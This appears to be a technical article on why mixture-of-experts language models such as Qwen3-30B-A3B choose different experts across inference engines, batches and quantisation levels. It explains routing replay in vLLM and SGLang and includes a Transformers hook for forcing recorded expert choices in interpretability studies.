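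### The GPT-4 explanation after 2025

The batch-size explanation has made the 2023 argument unnecessary. Models without experts also vary at temperature zero, as the flip rates for Qwen2.5 and Llama showed, so a limit on tokens per expert can't be the reason there. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues tested five hosted models at settings that should have been deterministic, and none was fully repeatable (*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*).

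The strongest evidence comes from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model. Thinking Machines Lab made its output identical across 1,000 completions by switching to batch-invariant kernels. Those kernels fix the order of additions but don't change how many tokens an expert can accept. If the server had been dropping tokens when experts filled up, some of the variation should have remained. So the server either had no limit on tokens per expert or had one that never affected the output.

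This doesn't show what OpenAI's servers did in 2023. GPT-4 may have had a capacity limit and rounding differences at the same time. But rounding differences alone are enough to explain varying answers, and the counts of distinct completions can't distinguish the two causes.

Researchers who run a model themselves can test whether differences in its activations come from a limit on tokens per expert or from rounding. If a batch contains eight copies of one token, all eight go to the same expert. If that expert has only two places, it processes two copies and skips six, so identical rows of one batch produce very different activations. Without a limit, most ordinary kernels give identical rows identical activations. Thinking Machines Lab mentions one exception, a method called stream-k, which splits sums differently for different parts of the output but causes only rounding differences.

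In a security study, Hayes and colleagues showed the effect on Mixtral-8x7B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Its standard code has no capacity limit, and the other prompts in a batch could change the model's answer to a simple sum only after the researchers added one.

### Limits in current software

Current software for open models generally has no limit on tokens per expert. In Transformers, none of the configuration fields Hugging Face lists for the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models sets a capacity. In the source code, the expert block passes the router's weights and expert numbers directly to the experts, with no step in between that could drop a token.

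vLLM works in the same way. In its version of the Qwen3 expert block for Intel's Gaudi chips, vLLM passes all tokens and routing logits to the experts without a capacity setting. When it runs a model through Transformers code, the function that runs the experts in vLLM receives the activations, the expert numbers and their weights, and has no parameter for a limit. The expert settings that vLLM documents for Qwen3-Next, which has 512 experts and uses 10 per token, don't include one either.

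The best evidence that SGLang does not limit tokens per expert is that its deterministic mode passed every test Xin and colleagues ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B, including those that replaced the other requests in the batch. A limit that dropped tokens would probably have caused failures, although a very loose one could have gone unnoticed.

Two older model families in Transformers do limit the number of tokens per expert, and one is the original Switch model. According to Hugging Face's *Switch Transformers*, each expert can process 64 tokens by default, and there is "no guarantee that each token is processed by an expert". If the user removes the default, the library calculates the capacity from the length of the text, not the size of the batch. This suggests that the limit applies within each text, so other prompts in the batch would not directly use up a prompt's places. They might still have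 an effect through padding, because the router does not ignore padding by default and the amount depends on the longest prompt in the batch.

The other is NLLB-MoE, a translation model from Meta. Its default in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* is also 64, and a separate setting for evaluation expresses the capacity as a fraction of the tokens. That fraction is 1.0 by default, so one expert could take every token and none would be dropped.

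Limits are more common in training software, where they are usually optional. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts* page for its Megatron training library describes a capacity factor that is off by default. Google's training library, MaxText, has several modes that never drop tokens and one that does, usually with a capacity factor between 1.0 and 1.25.

Training without dropping tokens tends to give better models. In the *MegaBlocks* comparison, the loss fell as capacity rose and was lowest when no token was dropped. Capacity limits also make silent errors possible. A *fix* to the training library DeepSpeed corrected a router that ranked tokens by logits instead of probabilities when it filled the experts. In the example attached to the fix, fewer than a tenth of the intended assignments survived, but the program kept running.

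Limits could also return to inference because they make it faster. When experts are spread over several GPUs, the other GPUs wait for the one with the most popular expert. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposed a limit to reduce this wait and reported that dropping 12% of overloaded tokens made Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct 85% faster. It also found that performance stayed competitive, but average performance is weak evidence that a token's activations are the same in two runs.

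### What to look for in a configuration

A researcher can search the model's configuration file and the engine's launch options for "capacity". The fields below are the most likely matches.

| Field | Where it appears | Value that prevents drops |
|---|---|---|
| `expert_capacity` | Switch and NLLB-MoE in Transformers | At least the number of tokens that share the limit |
| `moe_eval_capacity_token_fraction` | NLLB-MoE | 1.0 |
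| `moe_expert_capacity_factor` | NVIDIA's Megatron | `None` |
| `capacity_factor` | MaxText | −1, with `sparse_matmul=False` |

Neither `num_experts_per_tok` nor `router_aux_loss_coef` in the Qwen3 configuration limits how many tokens an expert can take, though both are easy to mistake for such a limit. `num_experts_per_tok` sets how many experts each token uses. `router_aux_loss_coef` sets the strength of the training penalty that spreads tokens across experts, which affects what the router learned but does not move or drop any token at inference.

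Finding no limit in the configuration file doesn't rule one out, because the file describes the model and an engine could add its own limit. A hook on the output of the expert block, such as `layers[20].mlp` in Qwen3-30B-A3B, provides a direct check. A token that every expert had dropped would have a row of 2,048 zeros, but a token that lost only some of its eight experts would have an ordinary-looking row, so the researcher should also compare the same text alone and in a crowded batch.

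The first expert layer is the best place for that comparison, since no earlier layer could have dropped anything. If the router chose the same experts both times, large changes in a few rows, with the rest equal or nearly equal, suggest a limit on tokens per expert. If the router's choices changed, the cause is more likely to be rounding near the top-K cutoff.

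## How often two engines choose different experts for the same text

A study that generates text in one engine and collects activations in another assumes that both engines choose the same experts for that text. In October 2025, Ma and colleagues tested that assumption for reinforcement learning, where one engine usually generates the answers and another trains the model on them.

The researchers used SGLang to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 20 million tokens in total, and saved the experts that the router chose for every token. They then ran the finished texts through Megatron, NVIDIA's training library, with the same weights, and compared the two records. Each token involves 48 routing decisions, one per expert layer, and each decision selects 8 of 128 experts.

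The engines chose different experts in about 10% of routing decisions. For 94% of tokens, the choice differed in at least one layer.

The two engines also gave the same tokens slightly different probabilities. Ma and colleagues estimated the divergence between the engines as the average of r − 1 − ln r, where r is Megatron's probability for a token divided by SGLang's. This average is zero when the probabilities agree. It was 1.535 × 10⁻³ for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without experts). The averages would be the same if every probability were off by about 5.6% for the first model and 3.6% for the second.

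The contrast is larger for the rare tokens where the engines disagree badly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for about 340 tokens in a million, against 9 in a million for Qwen3-8B. Model size doesn't explain this, since the figure did not rise with size among dense Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and was at most 62 in a million. Mixture-of-experts models also vary widely. Moonlight-16B-A3B had 17 such tokens in a million, about the same as the dense models, while a fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite had 2,250.

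### One rounding step at the top-K cutoff

Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 (0.015625) apart. Suppose SGLang's router gives expert 40 a logit of 2.515625 and expert 77 a logit of 2.5 for one token, and these are the eighth and ninth highest logits. The model runs only the top eight experts, so it runs expert 40 but not expert 77. If Megatron adds the same products in a different order and each logit shifts by one step, to 2.5 for expert 40 and 2.515625 for expert 77, then expert 77 runs instead.

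To see how much this matters, suppose the other seven chosen experts have logits of 4, 3.5, 3.25, 3, 2.875, 2.75 and 2.625. The softmax over the chosen eight gives the last expert a weight of 6.4%. If expert 40's logit had dropped by one step without falling out of the top eight, its weight would have changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The swap removes its whole contribution and puts another expert's in its place, so the layer's output changes by

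0.064 × (E₇₇(x) − E₄₀(x))

where E₇₇(x) and E₄₀(x) are the outputs of the two experts. The layer adds this difference to the residual stream. Every later router then gets a slightly different input, which can cause more swaps.

As with output tokens, rounding matters only when the scores are close. According to *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026), the set of chosen experts stays the same if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the lowest-scoring chosen expert and the highest-scoring one left out. With a gap of 0.05, each logit in the example could move by one step without changing the set. With a gap of one step, moves of that size could change the choice. If the two experts' logits round to the same number, the choice depends on how each engine's top-K routine orders equal values.

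Small gaps are common. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the gap at the cutoff in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model, and in a later instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was 0.047 to 0.078, depending on the model and the text, and 62% to 79% of decisions had a gap below 0.1. If the logits are near 2.5, the median gap is only three to five rounding steps.

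Near-ties between output tokens are much rarer than near-ties between expert scores. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the top two tokens were within 0.05 of each other at about 4% of positions. The difference makes sense because a model often scores one next token well above the rest, whereas the eighth- and ninth-highest of 128 expert scores tend to be close together. Each token also involves 48 expert selections but only one choice of output word, so rounding has more opportunities to change an expert.

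*MoE Pretraining* (2026) confirmed that swaps start at near-ties. It trained the same model with the work divided differently between machines, so the runs initially differed only by rounding. At training step 16, the 10% of decisions with the smallest gaps had changed 65 to 130 times as often as the rest. Soon afterwards, decisions with wide gaps were changing too, because the models' weights had diverged. Weights are fixed during inference, so this second stage doesn't happen there, but differences can still build up from layer to layer and from token to token.

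### Why 94% of tokens and not 99%

If each of 48 decisions differed independently with a probability of 10%, the share of tokens with at least one difference would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁸, or 99.4%. Ma and colleagues found 94%, so about 6% of tokens kept the same experts throughout, ten times the share expected if the differences were independent.

Differences between layers can't account for this. The mean difference per decision rose from 0.019 in the first layer to 0.21 in layer 36, then fell in the last few layers. But if all tokens were equally likely to be affected, uneven rates across layers would leave fewer tokens unaffected. For example, 81% of tokens are unaffected when two layers each have a rate of 10%, compared with 80% when one has a rate of 0% and the other 20%.

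So the changes must cluster on some tokens, but the clustering needn't be strong. If 15% of tokens had a 2% chance of a change in each layer and the rest had an 11.4% chance, the average would still be 10%, and 94% of tokens would have a change in at least one layer.

Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by how many experts differed. The digit 0 came first, with an average of 17 differing experts over the 48 layers. The other digits had between 14 and 16, and pieces of mathematical notation such as "frac" and "cdot" were also near the top. They suggest that a model's activations change more sharply while it calculates, which makes routing less stable, but they did not test this. The differences probably cluster on certain tokens partly for a simpler reason, which is that a change in one layer disturbs the input to all the routers above it.

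The average over all tokens was about six, which the paper describes as six routers, or six of the 48 layers. The definitions in its appendix suggest that the figure counts experts instead, because the maximum for one token is 384, or 48 layers times 8 experts. Counting experts also fits the 10% rate better. That rate works out to 4.8 affected layers per token, so six changed experts would be a little over one per affected layer, as one would expect if most changes are a single swap at the cutoff.

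### The same engine run twice

SGLang and Megatron use different kernels. SGLang also generated the answers one token at a time, in batches that changed as requests came and went, while Megatron processed finished texts. The two programs may also differ in more than the order of addition, for example if one uses a higher-precision format for some step. Ma and colleagues attribute the variation to rounding rather than mismatched formulas, but the comparison can't separate the two.

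It also lacks a baseline for how often two runs of the same engine disagree. If two runs of SGLang had disagreed in 10% of decisions, we could not attribute the disagreement with Megatron to the change of engine.

Later studies provide parts of the missing control. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged the experts that OLMoE used for 100 prompts in Transformers and repeated the passes at the same precision. In *Prefetch-Steered Routing*, Huang (2026) compared an engine built for OLMoE with a Hugging Face implementation of the same model. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Transformers with vLLM on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has 24 layers and uses four experts per token.

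| Study | Model | What differed between the passes | Routing decisions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakthivel and colleagues | OLMoE-1B-7B | Nothing | None |
| Huang | OLMoE-1B-7B | Kernels | 4.75% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Kernels, batches, decode against prefill | About 10% |
| Yu, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Kernels and possibly batches | 15% |

The first row makes it unlikely that routing varies at random from run to run. In the last row, vLLM also processed each text as a prompt, so decoding isn't necessary for a large disagreement. The disagreements in that row cluster as they do in Qwen3. If each layer changed independently at 15%, 1.8% of positions would have the same experts in all 24 layers, but Yu, Zhao and colleagues found 8.0%.

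In Verma's tests of dense models, two runs of Qwen3-8B in vLLM with the same attention kernel gave different text for 0.86% of maths prompts. Switching from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, with everything else the same, changed the text for 52% to 55%. This suggests that the choice of kernel affects the text far more than run-to-run variation does.

These studies still lack a control that compares SGLang with itself on Qwen3-30B-A3B, logging the experts while the server load changes. The failures that Xin and colleagues found in SGLang's default mode imply that its runs would not agree perfectly, but their tests compared log-probabilities and don't show how many experts changed. I would guess a disagreement rate well below 10%, but these studies don't establish it.

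Some evidence suggests that rounding alone can make machines choose different experts. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that computes in whole numbers, where the order of addition can't affect the result. At a fixed configuration, it chose the same experts on every type of hardware tested, for both OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This was one program on several machines, so it doesn't rule out differences in formula between SGLang and Megatron. Rerunning both engines in FP32 would be a more direct test, because rounding differences should nearly disappear while a difference in formula would remain.

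Some engines can choose different experts when run twice on the same text, for a reason unrelated to rounding. When a model doesn't fit on the GPU, some systems keep only some of the experts there and raise the routing logits of those already loaded, which reduces copying. The chosen experts then depend on which copies the system has started or finished. Huang changed only the number of copies allowed in progress at once, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, moved from 8.76 to 8.63. Repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.054. When routing followed a simulated cache that depended only on the text so far, the perplexity was the same in every run. Anyone who runs Qwen3-30B-A3B on a small GPU should check whether the software favours loaded experts, because fixed seeds and deterministic kernels won't remove this variation.

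### Activations from experts that did not produce the text

In the usual two-step workflow, the second pass over a 1,000-token response from Qwen3-30B-A3B involves 48,000 routing decisions. At Ma and colleagues' rates, about 4,800 of them would differ from those in the first pass. Only about 60 tokens would have the same experts in every layer.

Even those 60 would not have exactly the same activations, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, most of which went through at least one different expert. In the comparison by Yu, Zhao and colleagues, the two engines agreed on every recorded choice in the preceding text for only 0.25% of tokens.

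How much this matters depends on the claim. Six changed experts out of 384 is 1.6%, and each change tends to involve the expert with the least weight. A probe on the residual stream, trained on thousands of tokens, will probably give nearly the same result, especially in early layers, where fewer choices change. A claim that a particular expert in layer 36 processed a particular digit is much less reliable, because the second pass may select an expert that never ran when the model wrote that digit. The engines disagree most on mathematical text, which is a common choice for studying reasoning.

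The disagreement also affects measurements of an intervention's effects. Yu, Zhao and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that the two engines gave to the most likely next tokens.

| Positions | Standard deviation of the difference | Differences larger than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model (Qwen1.5-14B) | 0.079 | 0.003% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, same experts in all 24 layers | 0.240 | 4.5% |
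| Mixture-of-experts model, different experts in 7 or more layers | 0.457 | 18.5% |

If a researcher runs the baseline in vLLM and the steered model in Transformers, a difference of 0.5 could easily come from the change of engine. Both runs should use the same engine and batch shape.

The table shows an association but does not establish its cause. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that positions with the same experts still differed three times as much as in the dense model, perhaps because of different choices earlier in the text. They conclude that routing is a major amplifier of the mismatch but not its only source. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of routing by forcing Megatron to use SGLang's choices, and the divergence fell to about half, close to the dense model's.

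The only reliable way to check that two passes used the same experts is to save the expert numbers in the first pass and compare them with those in the second. Checking that the second pass would have picked the same tokens is not enough. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that two different sets of experts can give exactly the same output probabilities. For example, if experts 40 and 77 returned the same vector for a token, swapping them would change nothing downstream.

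### A second pass in 4 or 8 bits

Quantising a model with a router changes far more of its expert choices than switching engines does. Researchers may want to collect activations from a quantised copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B because the full model takes up a lot of GPU memory. Quantisation made almost no difference to a probe in the earlier comparison of 4-bit and 16-bit Llama-3-8B, but that model has no router.

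Sakthivel and colleagues ran identical text through Qwen3-30B-A3B at 16, 8 and 4 bits. On average, 0.32 of the eight experts in each routing decision changed at 8 bits and 0.80 changed at 4 bits. Ma and colleagues reported that six experts per token changed between SGLang and Megatron, which works out to 0.125 per decision. The 4-bit copy therefore changed about six times as many experts as the move between engines.

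Other studies also found a large effect, but their figures differ. Felicio found that 40% to 57% of decisions changed at 4 bits. Verma compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with a version compressed by AWQ, a widely used quantisation method, and found that 86.8% of the top-K sets changed in at least one position. This figure may be higher because it also counts changes in the order of the eight experts, but the methods and prompts differed too. The highest-scoring expert changed in 31% of cases in Verma's test, but in Sakthivel and colleagues' analysis of OLMoE, the top few experts almost never moved and nearly all changes were at the eighth and ninth ranks. I can't tell from these two studies whether the model or the quantisation method explains this difference.

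Keeping the router at full precision helps only a little. Verma's compressed model had unquantised routers but still changed most of its expert sets, because the routers received altered activations from the layers below. In OLMoE, exempting the 16 routers from 4-bit quantisation reduced the changes by 20%, and the model's predictions became slightly worse.

Software can also quantise less than the researcher intended. Version 5 of Transformers fuses the expert tensors, so the quantisation library bitsandbytes compressed only the attention layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and left the experts unquantised, without raising an error. A researcher testing "4-bit routing" in that setup would see fewer changes in expert choice than in a true 4-bit model. Checking the number format of the expert weights after loading catches this.

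Choosing different experts does not necessarily make a model worse. Sakthivel and colleagues recorded the experts that 4-bit OLMoE chose and forced the 16-bit model to use them. This reproduced only 2.7% of the quality lost to quantisation, and the other 97.3% came from errors in the weights. Forcing the 16-bit model to use its own recorded choices changed nothing, so the method itself added no error. They attribute the small effect of routing to the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts doing nearly the same job for a given token.

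Felicio ran the opposite experiment, giving quantised models the original model's routing. Routing accounted for 7% to 15% of the changes in the most probable token at 4 bits, and 48% to 66% at 8 bits, where errors in the weights are smaller.

*EAC-MoE* (2025) found that changed expert choices alone made predictions significantly worse in 3-bit versions of Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and that restoring the original choices improved the quantised models. Mixtral uses only two of its eight experts per token, so one swap can replace a large part of a layer's output. That might explain the more reassuring result for OLMoE, which uses eight experts per token, but it wouldn't explain the result for DeepSeek-MoE.

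A small loss in quality doesn't mean that a quantised model chooses the same experts as the original. If two experts are nearly interchangeable, the model can answer equally well with either, so a quantised second pass can record the wrong one. A study that names individual experts needs activations from the unquantised model, even when the 4-bit copy gives the same answers.

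## Recording expert choices in vLLM and SGLang and replaying them

If a second pass over generated text uses different experts, its activations come from a computation that did not produce the text. Routing replay prevents this. The engine that generates the text saves the indices of the experts it used for each token, and the second pass uses those experts instead of the ones its own routers would select. vLLM and SGLang can both save these indices.

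Ma and colleagues developed this form of replay for reinforcement learning. If Megatron, which does the training, picks a different expert for a token than SGLang did, it computes the token's probability with the wrong expert. It also updates that expert's weights, although the expert was not used to generate the answer.

### The replay formula

Take one token in one expert layer. In the first run, the router computes the logits s₁ = x₁W from its input x₁. The top-K mask I is a row of 128 ones and zeros, with a one for each of the eight highest logits. In the second run, rounding has changed the input to x₂, so the logits are s₂ = x₂W. Replay keeps the first run's mask and recomputes everything else:

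gᵢ = Iᵢ exp(s₂ᵢ) / Σⱼ Iⱼ exp(s₂ⱼ)

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x₂)

In the earlier example of a near-tie, experts 40 and 77 had logits of 2.515625 and 2.5 in SGLang and the reverse in Megatron. Without replay, Megatron runs expert 77 instead of expert 40. With replay, it runs expert 40 but uses its own logit of 2.5, so the expert's weight is 6.3% instead of the 6.4% in SGLang.

Ma and colleagues kept the second run's logits so that training could still adjust the router. Weights copied from SGLang would have been constants, and the router would have learned nothing from them. Interpretability studies usually don't train the router, so copying the weights would suit them better, but neither engine's record includes them.

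### How much replay narrows the gap between engines

Ma and colleagues repeated their comparison of SGLang and Megatron on Qwen3-30B-A3B with replay on. The estimated divergence fell from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, close to that of the dense Qwen3-8B. This is equivalent to a uniform error in the probabilities of about 3.9%, down from 5.6%. About a tenth as many tokens had large disagreements.

In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested replay on the same model in two reinforcement learning systems, their own (Relax) and veRL. Replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% in both. Ma and colleagues found that replay halved their divergence, which grows with the square of the log-probability difference, so the difference itself fell by about 30%. If the Relax figure is an average difference, the two studies roughly agree, and well over half of the difference remains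 after replay.

Several of Ma and colleagues' training runs without replay collapsed, one after 60 of 180 planned steps, but none of the runs with replay did.

The overhead depends on the implementation. Ma and colleagues built replay into veRL and measured a 3.45% slowdown, while the Relax team measured 32% for veRL and 1.9% for its own system. Relax sends the records directly between GPUs instead of packing them into Python objects first. For interpretability, the relevant overhead comes from recording, and vLLM's developers measured a throughput loss of about 2%.

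### Switching on the record

vLLM and SGLang both have an `--enable-return-routed-experts` launch flag, which is off by default. SGLang also needs a setting in each request, according to the documentation for slime, a reinforcement learning framework that uses SGLang to generate text.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Per-request setting | None | `return_routed_experts` set to true |
| Where the record appears | `routed_experts` in each completion | `routed_experts` inside `meta_info` |
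| Shape | [tokens − 1, layers, K] | [tokens − 1, layers, K] |

In vLLM, Swift's *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, the documentation of another training framework, gives 0.14.0 as the minimum version for replay.

For a five-token prompt and a three-token response from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the array has shape [7, 48, 8]. Row 0 lists the experts that processed the first prompt token, eight for each of the 48 layers. As with activations captured during generation, the last generated token has no row, and row 4 lists the experts used to predict the first generated token.

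The layout in vLLM has changed between versions. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes an older version, in which the engine returned one array for the prompt and another for the response. A script written for that version would look for `prompt_routed_experts`, and a script written for the single array would miss the prompt on the older version. Checking the number of rows catches both mistakes.

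All 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B have experts, so position 20 in the array is `layers[20]`. Some other models begin with a few dense layers. If the array for such a model includes only the expert layers, the researcher has to add the number of dense layers to the array position to get the model's layer index.

Each expert number from 0 to 127 fits in one byte, so recording the expert choices of Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 384 bytes per token, or 384 kilobytes for a 1,000-token response. Storing all the routing logits in a 16-bit format would take 32 times as much space.

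vLLM's *Routed Experts E2E* is an example script for this model that can test whether the record repeats. It generates up to 50 tokens for each of 20 prompts at temperature zero in batch-invariant mode, then does the same again and compares the two records. The comparison is too lenient for research. For each token, the script adds up all the expert numbers and compares only the totals, so replacing experts 40 and 77 with 41 and 76 would count as a match. It also allows mismatches in up to 5% of tokens. Comparing the sets of experts layer by layer is stricter and takes only a line of code.

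### Errors in the record

The recorder is safer than a hand-written hook inside the server, because fast kernels can bypass such a hook. When vLLM runs a BF16 model with its usual kernels, it chooses the experts in a separate step, and the recorder copies the result. For some 8-bit models, a single fused kernel chooses and runs the experts, so a Python hook on the separate selection step is never called. To record the choices, vLLM gives the kernel a buffer, and the kernel writes the indices of the chosen experts into it. In vLLM's current source code, the engine stops with an error if a fused kernel can't do this.

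An earlier version of vLLM's own recorder used Python callbacks, and a replayed CUDA graph could return stale data. The developers replaced the callbacks with a fixed buffer that the graph writes to on every replay.

With speculative decoding, a hook that appends a row of expert choices for each processed token also records rejected tokens. Suppose the newest token is A and a draft model guesses that B, C and D come next. The large model processes all four tokens, accepts B, replaces C with X, and processes X in the next step. The hook now has rows for A, B, C, D and X, although the text is A, B, X. Keeping only the first three rows would leave C's experts in X's place.

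vLLM stores each row under the position of its token, so the row for X overwrites the row for C. Only the rows past the end of the text are left over, and vLLM trims them. A researcher who writes a recorder has to do both.

LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes keeping extra copies of some experts as one way to balance work between GPUs. Each expert then has a logical number that identifies it in the model, and each copy has a physical number that identifies its place on the GPUs. Modular's *single group router eplb* documents a kernel that picks experts by logical number, converts each to a physical number with a table for that layer, and outputs both lists of numbers.

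If a study records physical expert numbers and replays them as logical ones, the replay runs the wrong experts. Suppose a balancer adds 32 copies to a layer with 128 experts. A recorded 131 reveals the mistake because the model has no expert 131, but a recorded 12 looks normal even if it refers to a copy of expert 40. Very low agreement with an ordinary pass is another sign, since two unrelated sets of eight experts out of 128 share only 0.5 experts on average.

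The simplest precaution is to leave expert load balancing off, which is the default in SGLang. When it is on, SGLang by default rearranges the experts every 1,000 iterations, so a single table may not be enough to convert the physical expert numbers from a long run back to logical ones.

The older vLLM version records −1 as the expert choice for positions that came from the prefix cache. Python treats an index of −1 as the last item, so code that doesn't check for it would use expert 127 for those tokens without raising an error. This version also returns `None` instead of the record for a request that the server interrupts and resumes.

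The newer code ties each row to the cached keys and values of its token, so a later request that reuses a cached prompt also gets the record of which experts originally processed it. Its buffer starts filled with zeros, however, and zero is a valid expert number, so the example script's check that all numbers lie in the valid range would miss rows the engine never filled. Checking every row for duplicates finds them, because the router picks eight different experts.

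Slime's developers warn that SGLang's gateway, which distributes requests among several servers, rebuilds responses in a fixed format and may drop the field containing the whole record of expert choices. Sending requests directly to the server avoids this.

### A second pass with forced experts

The two-step workflow needs a few additions to use replay:

1. Generate the text in batch-invariant mode with recording on. Save the input and output token IDs, the log-probability of each output token and the expert numbers. In vLLM, `--logprobs-mode raw_logprobs` avoids log-probabilities that sampling settings have altered.
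2. Check that the record has one row fewer than the text has tokens, and that each layer's eight numbers are different and lie between 0 and 127.
3. Run the same token IDs, without the last one, through the hooked model twice, once with its own choice of experts and once with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the log-probabilities of the response tokens in both passes with those from vLLM.
5. Collect the activations from the pass with the recorded experts, and report how often the model would have chosen differently.

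The forcing has to cover the prompt as well as the response, because attention carries information from the prompt tokens into the later ones.

The code below continues the earlier Transformers example. `routed` is the array from vLLM for one text, and `full_ids` is a one-row tensor of that text's prompt and response tokens.

```python
rec = torch.as_tensor(routed.astype("int64")).cuda()  # [tokens - 1, 48, 8]
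differs, gap = {}, {}

def replay(i):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        scores, weights, chosen = output
        forced = rec[:, i]
        s = F.linear(args[0], module.weight)
        p = F.softmax(s, dim=-1, dtype=torch.float).gather(-1, forced)
        g = p / p.sum(-1, keepdim=True)
        differs[i] = (forced.sort(-1).values
                      != chosen.sort(-1).values).any(-1).cpu()
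        inside = s.gather(-1, forced).amin(-1)
        outside = s.scatter(-1, forced, float("-inf")).amax(-1)
        gap[i] = (inside - outside).float().cpu()
        return scores, g.to(weights), forced
    return hook

handles = [layer.mlp.gate.register_forward_hook(replay(i))
           for i, layer in enumerate(model.model.layers)]
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(full_ids[:, :-1].cuda(), use_cache=False)
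finally:
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()
share = torch.stack(list(differs.values())).float().mean()
```

The hook replaces the router's weights and expert numbers. It applies the softmax before selecting the experts, which gives the same weights as the replay formula.

Two controls test the code. Forcing the hooked model to use the experts it chose in an ordinary pass should leave the logits unchanged, as in the control that Sakthivel and colleagues ran on OLMoE. Forcing a deliberately wrong record, such as one with every expert number shifted by one, should make the predictions much worse. If it doesn't, the model isn't using the forced numbers.

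Training frameworks include similar checks. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* describes a debugging mode that checks whether each token still has its own record after the software has cut up and repacked the texts. The mode can also compare the experts used in the forward pass with the ones the framework installed. If vLLM returns too few rows, the framework uses the ordinary router for the missing tokens and logs their share, which should normally be zero or close to it. An interpretability study that uses the ordinary router to fill gaps should also report this share.

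If replay helped, the log-probabilities from the pass with recorded experts should be closer to vLLM's than those from the ordinary pass. If they are further away, the likely causes are rows matched to the wrong tokens or experts numbered incorrectly. Such errors can be missed in the mean when they affect only a few texts, so it is worth listing the largest differences too.

### How close each choice was

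The record contains expert numbers but no routing logits. It shows that expert 40 processed a token, but not whether the router scored it far above expert 77 or almost equal to it. The logits have to come from the second pass, where the hook can compute them. For each token and layer, the code saves

gap = (lowest logit among the recorded experts) − (highest logit among the others)

The second run agrees with the first run's choice when the gap is positive and would have chosen differently when it is negative. If the gap is zero, two experts tie in the second run and the top-K routine breaks the tie. In the example with experts 40 and 77, the gap in Megatron is 2.5 − 2.515625 = −0.015625, which is one BF16 step for logits of that size.

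The size of a negative gap helps identify its cause. Rounding would produce gaps of a few steps. If many gaps are around −1, the second pass probably has the wrong tokens, weights or expert numbers. Differences can build up over the layers, so larger gaps are less suspicious in layer 40 than in layer 0.

These logits come from the second run, so they only estimate how close the choice was during generation. The estimate is good enough for a gap of 1.5, because a small rounding error would not change the conclusion. For a gap of 0.01, the record shows which expert the first run ranked higher, but the second run's logits can't.

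The share of expert choices that differ depends on whether replay is on. Ma and colleagues found 10% in ordinary passes, where one swap can cause others in later layers. With replay on, the recorded experts produce each router's input, so `share` should be lower. The ordinary pass shows how far the activations would have drifted without replay, and the forced pass shows how often the routers' choices differ from the recorded ones when everything before them used the same experts. A study should report both and label each.

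### What replay leaves unequal

Even with the same experts in every layer, the two runs compute slightly different numbers. The expert weights g come from the second run's logits, the experts process x₂ instead of x₁, and attention uses the second program's kernels. In a 4-bit copy of the model, the forced experts' parameters also differ from the originals.

Replay does not make the passes bitwise identical. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) introduces a training system built on SGLang that offers replay and a separate feature called Zero-KL Alignment. Zero-KL Alignment matches attention, matrix multiplication, number formats and batching between SGLang and a training engine, and in supported configurations the difference in log-probabilities stays exactly zero. It works only for the Qwen 3 family and does not cover a Transformers script with hooks. A study that needs the exact activations from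 generation has to capture them in the server during generation.

Replay's developers built it for training, and the evidence for it concerns token probabilities and the stability of reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues did not test whether replay brings the residual stream at layer 20 closer to its value during generation, or whether a probe gives the same answer. A researcher can check this on a few dozen texts by capturing one layer's activations inside the server and comparing them with those from a second pass with replay and one without.

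Replay can also distort an experiment that changes activations. Suppose a hook steers the model at layer 10 during a pass with forced experts. The altered residual stream might have caused the router in layer 11 to select other experts, but replay prevents this. The measured effect then excludes any effect that steering would have had through routing. Measuring how steering affects the model as it normally runs requires letting the router select experts during the steered pass.

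The restriction can be useful for separating the two effects. Swift's documentation describes an older form of replay, called R2, that records the experts in the training engine and reuses them in the same engine after the weights have changed. The interpretability equivalent is to record the experts in an unsteered pass and force them in a steered one, both in Transformers. Comparing the result with a steered pass that routes freely shows how much of the effect depends on changes of expert. Both passes should run on the same tokens, because steering during generation can change the text, and the recorded rows would then belong to different tokens.

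## Studies that interpret routing decisions, and how stable their evidence is

Replay uses a record of expert choices to repeat a run. Many researchers also hope to use this record to learn what each expert does, by looking at which tokens it receives. If one expert received mostly medical text and another mostly code, people could describe a mixture-of-experts model part by part. Several groups tested this idea in 2026 and reached different conclusions. All of them rely on router decisions, which rounding can change, so it matters how many decisions could change before each conclusion no longer held.

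### Several unrelated topics in one expert

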